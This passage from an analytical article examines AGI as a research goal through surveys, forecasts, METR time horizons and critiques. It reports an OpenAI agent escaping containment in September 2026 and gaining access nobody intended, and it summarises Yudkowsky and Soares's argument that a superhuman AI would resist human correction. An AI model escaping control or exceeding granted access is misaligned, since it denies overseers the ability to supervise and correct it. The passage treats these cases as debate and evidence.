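Two days before the launch, Sam Altman had dismissed the term in the Sources interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but said it still mattered to OpenAI for raising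 money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips, wrote a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived.

### Objections and replies

Ben Goertzel, who spread the term AGI in the 2000s, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is close to a concession that Astra is at human level, since a machine that can do whatever a leading researcher can do would meet most definitions of that. However, Goertzel was speaking only of his own uses for Astra.

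His point about creativity is harder to test, but mathematics offers some evidence against it. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and one of them recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved part of a result that had stood for more than 80 years, on unusually large gaps between primes. Goertzel could answer that people had already posed both problems, and that choosing a worthwhile problem takes a different kind of creativity.

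Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power for simple questions. He expects it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less and to learn better. This standard is higher than human ability, so a system could fail it and still be AGI.

Efficiency does matter under Chollet's definition, however, and Astra's efficiency record is mixed. It needed fewer actions than people in the games, but that count excludes what it learned in training. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

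Walsh confidently predicted that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such a failure would disqualify Astra as AGI only under a definition that requires every human ability. The charter requires only the ability to do most valuable work, and employers seldom pay for things that an eight-year-old can do.

### Time horizons

The evaluation organization METR avoids the problem of definition by measuring how long a task AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

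p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a b of 0.86.

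*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If b is still 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 5.4 hours and 42% of those that take a 40-hour week. At the same doubling rate, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in a little over nine months.

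Anyone can test these figures by giving a model 27-hour tasks and seeing whether it succeeds about half the time, which is not possible with a verdict on AGI. The figures also show no particular jump that would mark the arrival of AGI. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a program or person can check, so it is of little use for estimating how long a model could run a hospital ward.

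## Surveys of researchers and counts of projects

Only a few dozen founders and executives made AGI a company goal. Surveys of other researchers show whether they thought AGI was possible, when they expected it and whether they wanted it. Lists of AGI projects show how many teams were trying to build it.

### The first polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would need to reach adult human intelligence. Most said 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

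Opinion was no more hopeful in 2006, when a conference marked 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. But most of the experts surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference expected human-level AI within the coming decades.

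The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People from AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was also 2040. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median was 2050.

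### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts. Its definition of "high-level machine intelligence" is also stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports on the first survey, defines the term as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

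| Survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | 2047 |

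The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in those years, and then moved 13 years closer in the next year. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys. The wording was nearly identical each time, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains for the first two. But the 2023 survey covered authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so its respondents differed somewhat from those in 2022.

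Smaller changes in these dates mean little. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016. The group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but chance could easily explain a 14-year shift among so few people.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought."

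### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a combined answer of 2116, which is 69 years later than the answer for every task. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so neither group was systematically more optimistic than the other. The word "occupation" probably made respondents think of a surgeon's or teacher's job as a whole instead of as a list of tasks.

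A subtler change of wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts gave some people a number of years and asked for the probability, and gave others a probability and asked for the number of years. The first version tends to produce later dates.

The headline year also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. An analyst who uses the mean, which is 50%, will report 2047 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, while one who uses the median, which is 40%, will report a later year.

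### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023 did not take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she told Scientific American that she suspects such surveys attract junior researchers and people who are "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

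AI Impacts has done more than most pollsters to limit this bias. According to its *FAQ*, it paid people about $50 each to take part and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up details about people who had not replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. If they had taken part at the average rate, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date. These checks cannot show whether people who answer surveys about the future hold different opinions from people of the same sex and education who ignore them.

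### Inevitable, but not by scaling

Two surveys asked more directly about AGI. In summer 2024 a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and got 4,260 usable replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of these respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts every survey that someone started. Usable replies came from 4.3% of those invited.

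O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, so it is unclear what the 51% agreed to. Somebody who expects it in 2030 and somebody who expects it in 2300 could both call it inevitable. Still, the answers were related to other views. Among people who rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who accepted it. Those who accepted it were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

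The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, conducted the other survey for its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) asked 475 people whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. When asked to choose, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI.

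The two surveys are compatible, because a person can be sure both that AGI will come and that it needs new ideas. The AAAI sample probably leaned towards doubt. It was 67% academic and 19% corporate, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, and the society dates from 1979, when most AI researchers built systems from hand-written symbols and rules. Sixty percent of respondents thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, The Decoder reports, but few people at the largest AI companies would agree.

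Asking researchers to choose between safe systems and AGI was also strange, since every company that pursues AGI says it wants both. The answers still show that most of these researchers did not consider AGI the field's main purpose. Researchers who expect AGI do not necessarily want it soon. In a survey from autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

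### Why LeCun and Sutskever doubt scaling

The AAAI respondents said current systems are weak at long-term planning, continual learning and understanding the physical world. Two pioneers of deep learning have argued this in more detail.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that text is too poor a source of knowledge. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried some 2 million bytes a second. The total is 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly three times the size of the largest text collections used for training in 2024. LeCun wants networks that learn from video to predict what will happen in the world, in outline rather than pixel by pixel. His estimate shows how little of human experience is in text. But people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so large amounts of visual data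 cannot be essential.

LeCun also argues that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. This assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Since o1, models have learned to check and correct their own reasoning, and their scores have risen as they reasoned for longer, whereas the formula predicts that they would fall.

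Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because his 2017 letters did much to persuade OpenAI to scale. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that an age of research had begun again, this time with big computers. His reasons included the finite supply of text and the fact that models generalize much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but will probably have a worse career than one who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He did not doubt that AGI would come, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

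Both men now run companies that are betting on new methods, and Sutskever's has far less money for chips than OpenAI. The executives who defend scaling also have a financial interest in the question, because their companies have already bought the chips.

The writer Benjamin Todd gave the usual reply in March 2025, arguing that progress had four sources (training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and programs that let models work as agents) and that all four would keep working through 2028. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that so far they have. Three of the four had barely begun to matter when GPT-4 came out, so the disagreement is partly about what "current approaches" means. The 76% may well have been right if it means training ever larger models on ever more text, but their doubt looks much weaker if it includes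 everything that laboratories have since added to language models. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 also comes close to the ability Sutskever found missing, if its notes count as learning.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd also compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records at predicting world events).

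| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
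| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

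The ranking of the leaders is the least reliable part of this, because they did not answer the panel's questions and Todd had to judge them on looser public statements. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress more exactly in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. By February 2026 AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by July their preliminary figure was 75%. Yet even they underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to have an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

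The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the AI Impacts surveys, since its forecast comes from the same series as the date of 2047. The researchers were wrong by 28 years about a question within their own field, less than two years before the event. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check the answers. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their mistakes about benchmarks therefore don't show that they were equally wrong about when machines will do every task.

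### Counting projects

Seth Baum, who had helped to survey the AGI conference in 2009, published a list of 45 AGI projects in 2017. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 active projects in 2020. A second search usually finds projects that the first one missed, so the increase does not mean that 27 teams started in those three years.

Most of the projects on the 2017 list were small. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. The most common stated aims were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge, and few projects gave profit as their purpose. As with the companies' announcements, these are only the aims that people were willing to publish.

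The lists show that work on AGI had spread well beyond two laboratories before ChatGPT, but they count a professor with two students the same as DeepMind. Access to computing power mattered more than the number of projects. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (Science, 2023), found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to work in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. A few companies could therefore make AGI the aim of the most expensive research without persuading most of the field.

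### Researchers and company leaders

*Expert Survey* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying in November 2024 that the field was "rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" to AGI in the next few years. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts a year earlier gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, about 20 years later than Amodei's remark seems to imply.

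Part of the difference between Amodei's date and the survey's comes from their definitions. Amodei's "powerful AI" doesn't need a body, while the survey's machines have to beat people at every task, including plumbing and surgery. According to Science News, the usual meaning of AGI narrowed from any task a person can do to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones. Meanwhile, the definition in the best-known surveys widened from Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" to every task. A researcher who expected AI to do most office work by 2030 and to repair roofs by 2060 could agree with Amodei and still give the survey a late date.

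The samples also exaggerate the difference. Among the people who answered O'Donovan's team, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, while companies were building nearly all the largest models. People convinced that AGI was close had good reason to join those companies, and many who did stopped publishing much of their work, which made them harder for pollsters to find.

Differences in survey wording and sampling explain less of the disagreement about priorities. In the AAAI survey, respondents who preferred a focus on acceptable risks and benefits outnumbered those who preferred pursuing AGI directly by more than three to one. A majority of respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too much influence over what AI researchers work on.

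## Arguments for and against AGI as a goal

Whether AGI is a good goal is partly a question of fact. Evidence can show whether general systems work better than specialised ones and whether the goal changed what investors paid for. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much risk faster science is worth and whether they want machines to do the science at all, and evidence cannot settle those questions.

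### What general systems can offer

Supporters of the goal can point out that general systems have worked. IBM built Watson for one quiz show, while GPT-6 Astra answers science questions, operates office software and learns unfamiliar games. Specialised programs still do better at some tasks, but a general system can use those programs. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of chess. Language models play it poorly, but an agent that can run code could download a chess program and beat anyone.

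Companies still write a lot of extra code to make general models reliable at jobs such as booking travel. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that models could learn to handle the unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which is slow. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, asks whether better models will instead transfer skills from fields where data is easy to collect. The question is empirical, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 slightly favour transfer, since models mastered games that came without instructions. But mistakes in a game are harmless, unlike booking an airline ticket for the wrong day.

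A distant aim can also organise research. OpenAI's leaders wrongly expected self-play to lead to AGI, but because their goal was general ability and not just a good Dota program, they could switch to language models without changing it. But several of the most important steps towards general systems came from people with narrower aims. Google's researchers developed the transformer for translation, and the Toronto team built AlexNet to classify pictures.

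The goal of AGI changed what some investors funded, as the money raised by Safe Superintelligence shows, but its effect on spending at Google and Meta is much less clear.

The largest expected benefits are in science and medicine. Demis Hassabis said in an interview that AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new energy sources (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

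Narayanan replies in a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If scientists took five years to find a drug and ten to test it, AI that found the drug instantly would shorten the whole process by only a third. Amodei had anticipated this objection and argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a drug with a large, obvious effect would need less testing. Better candidates would also produce more medicines even if no trial became shorter, because about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

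So far, mathematics provides clearer evidence of faster discovery than medicine, because checking a proof doesn't require patients. In the same lecture, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Within two months AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and by December the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman had mentioned AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Narayanan's other claim, that AI does best where answers can be checked, has held up much better.

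These successes have made a dispute about values more urgent, though further proofs by machines could not settle it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Other mathematicians think the point is for people to develop understanding slowly through their own work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, as if mathematicians were spectators. He thinks they should decide what they want to happen.

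### Should cautious people build it first?

Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave another reason for pursuing AGI, which applies even if AGI is dangerous. They argued that somebody will build it and that whoever does so first will have great influence over what happens next, so it is better for cautious people to be in the lead than to leave the work to others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology carries no risk, but that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

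Whether a more careful company reduces the risk from AGI by starting to develop it depends on how its entry affects the other developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if an existing developer builds AGI first and 10% if the newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each developer's risk by five percentage points, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. A company can therefore increase the overall risk even if it is more careful than all its competitors.

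Some evidence supports this worry. Fear of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then set off the "code red" at Google. Defenders of the argument can point out that Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022, and this did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT that November.

It is also hard to say who the cautious people are, because several founders of AI labs have each thought they were the safest people to be in charge, and they cannot all be right. Musk feared what Hassabis would do with AGI, Brockman and Sutskever feared what Musk would do with it, and Amodei left OpenAI to do the work differently.

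Many people trying to build AGI would like more time. According to the newsletter post *6/4* (2026), Hassabis has said roughly that slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Such people therefore disagree with those who want a halt mainly about whether governments and companies can arrange one, which is more a political question than one of values.

### Six traps

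In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that aiming for AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps" that affect AI research in general and that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

They call the first the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share an aim because they use the same word. The Taipei Times (2025) lists some of the meanings in use. For Hassabis, AGI has to think like a person in all respects, for Yann LeCun it has to operate in the physical world, and for Musk it has to be smarter than the smartest human. Hardly anyone disputes these differences, and the usual reply is that researchers should define the term better, as DeepMind tries to do with its levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such efforts can help.

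Vague terms can also "supercharge bad science". One research group took a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual setting as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests a human faculty nobody had tested for. But researchers can study general systems without such words. They can use METR's time horizons, for example, to make predictions that could prove false.

Another trap is to present a choice of values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence looks neutral, but it gives more weight to simpler environments, so doing well in a coin game counts far more than running a hospital well. Its defenders can answer that the formula states its weights openly, so critics can propose others, although which weights are right cannot be determined mathematically.

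In a "goal lottery", a term modelled on Hooker's "hardware lottery", people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives instead of its merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which suits a company that needs revenue. However, luck and incentives can also keep people from pursuing a goal, as the fear of looking like a crank once did with AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite the long neglect of deep learning as a mistake of this kind.

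Some critics of AGI as a goal use the term "generality debt" for relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. If a developer advertises a program for any environment, nobody knows under which conditions to test it. A supporter of AGI could reply that language models turned out to be useful for many things their developers had not planned, and that deciding the uses in advance might have prevented this.

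The last trap is the exclusion of people and academic disciplines from decisions that affect them. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed privately to define AGI by $100 billion in profits, although OpenAI says AGI should benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin's group also mentions image-recognition programs that mistook Black people for gorillas. These errors came to light in 2015, before most companies had named AGI as a goal, so they show the harm of exclusion but not that pursuing AGI made it worse.

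Much of the paper has the same problem. Its central claim is causal, but it relies on examples, most of which could have occurred without any talk of AGI. A better test would compare papers that name AGI as their aim with similar papers that do not, and count the vague or exaggerated claims in each group.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They suggest dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches. This would protect the field if its main approach turned out to be wrong, but it could hold back methods that show their full advantage only at large scale. If the field wants one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". Few people would object to that, but it is even less specific than AGI.

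### The movements behind the goal

In 2024, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named seven ideologies that they believe drive the attempt to build AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They called the group TESCREAL, after the initials. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

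*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument that the TESCREAL movements trace back to eugenics, whose followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and rich backers, expect technology to bring utopia or apocalypse, and are preoccupied with IQ. Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics.

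The funding is the strongest part of this evidence. Gebru and Torres count Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk among the backers of these ideologies or their vision of the future, and all three invested in DeepMind. But John McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines with general intelligence in 1955, before most of these movements existed, and rivalry and profit explain Alibaba's and Meta's interest at least as well as ideology does. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds such views, which makes their claim fairer but harder to test. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), itself critical of AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

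The history of an idea also cannot show whether it is a good one. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, introduced regression. Researchers use this kind of statistical method to fit scaling laws, and nobody rejects scaling laws because of Galton's eugenics.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge for the traffic it will carry, but nobody can test a system for every possible use. They therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited purpose. Developers can reply that they test general models on many particular tasks and can restrict what the models are used for.

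Narayanan's team has found evidence that such tests fail to measure reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks may handle the same 70% every time, in which case a company can safely use it for those, or it may fail at any task without warning three times in ten. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished the two cases. The team also measured models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

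### Forecasts as a way to raise money

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI an example of "deep hype", meaning promises so large and so far in the future that nobody can check them yet. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise about AGI can survive because its meaning, uses and date are all uncertain. If leaders call AGI imminent, investors feel they must hurry, and if it does not arrive, the leaders can move the date. In this view, warnings of catastrophe also sustain the hype because they make the technology sound powerful and its developers sound responsible.

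Some evidence fits this account, such as Brockman's remark that people who expected AGI soon were eager to invest in OpenAI. The account fits Shane Legg less well, since he published his forecast before he had a company to fund.

Belsunces Gonçalves also treats a disputed claim as settled by calling AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and writes that AGI has no clear path to profit. The large revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from existing models, not from a finished AGI, but it shows that investors were not paying only for a story. The study also places the open letter asking for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, although it dates the letter to 22 March. Its account of how the publicity developed depends on the order of these events.

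A larger problem is that both hopes and warnings count as hype, so it is hard to imagine what a sincere believer could say that would not. Texts can show what people promised, when, and whether they told friends the same thing as the public, but not whether they believed it, since a believer and a salesperson may write the same sentence. Actions are better evidence of belief when people could lose something by taking them, as when Brockman and Sutskever challenged Musk, their largest donor, in 2017.

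### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI may be as important as electricity but reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue that AGI is a poor goal because reaching it would not immediately change anything. The Manhattan Project had a clear finish because an atomic explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. With AI, companies must first turn a model into useful products, and people must then adopt them and reorganize their work.

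Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy without further improvement once people overcome the obstacles to using them. He expects that to take decades.

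AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow and that progress has strict speed limits. The evidence so far is mixed, since AI companies' revenue has exceeded the forecasts but employment and output show no large effect yet. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Critics of AGI companies also argue from motives, and in both cases this is weak evidence about who is right.

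Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears of AI by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, while power depends on what people allow it to do, so they argue that society can keep even very capable systems under supervision. The OpenAI agent that escaped in September 2026 is a problem for this view because it gained access that nobody had meant to give it. The escape shows that people do not always control how much power a system has, although a single case does not show that supervision must fail.

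Narayanan also thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian, even if the AI did exactly what its designers intended.

### The case for not building it

Some people oppose the goal because they believe the companies can reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot choose an AI system's aims precisely, because they train the system rather than write it line by line. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue whatever aims it ended up with, and nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference. People could not correct the mistake afterwards because the system would be able to stop them.

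Critics have often called such fears speculative. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists would have predicted warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he criticizes people who respond by demanding a new sign. These events make very capable AI much harder to dismiss, but they are weaker evidence that it would turn against people, since an agent can leave a test environment just to finish its task. However, an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, and an agent that ignores its limits in this way is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

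Opponents of superintelligence have moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

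The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The bill's supporters have a reason to define the banned systems broadly, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But whether a system is legal would then depend on the bill's list of traits, and courts would have the same trouble with definitions that OpenAI and Microsoft had in their contract. An American law also would not bind Chinese companies, so a lasting ban would require an agreement with China.
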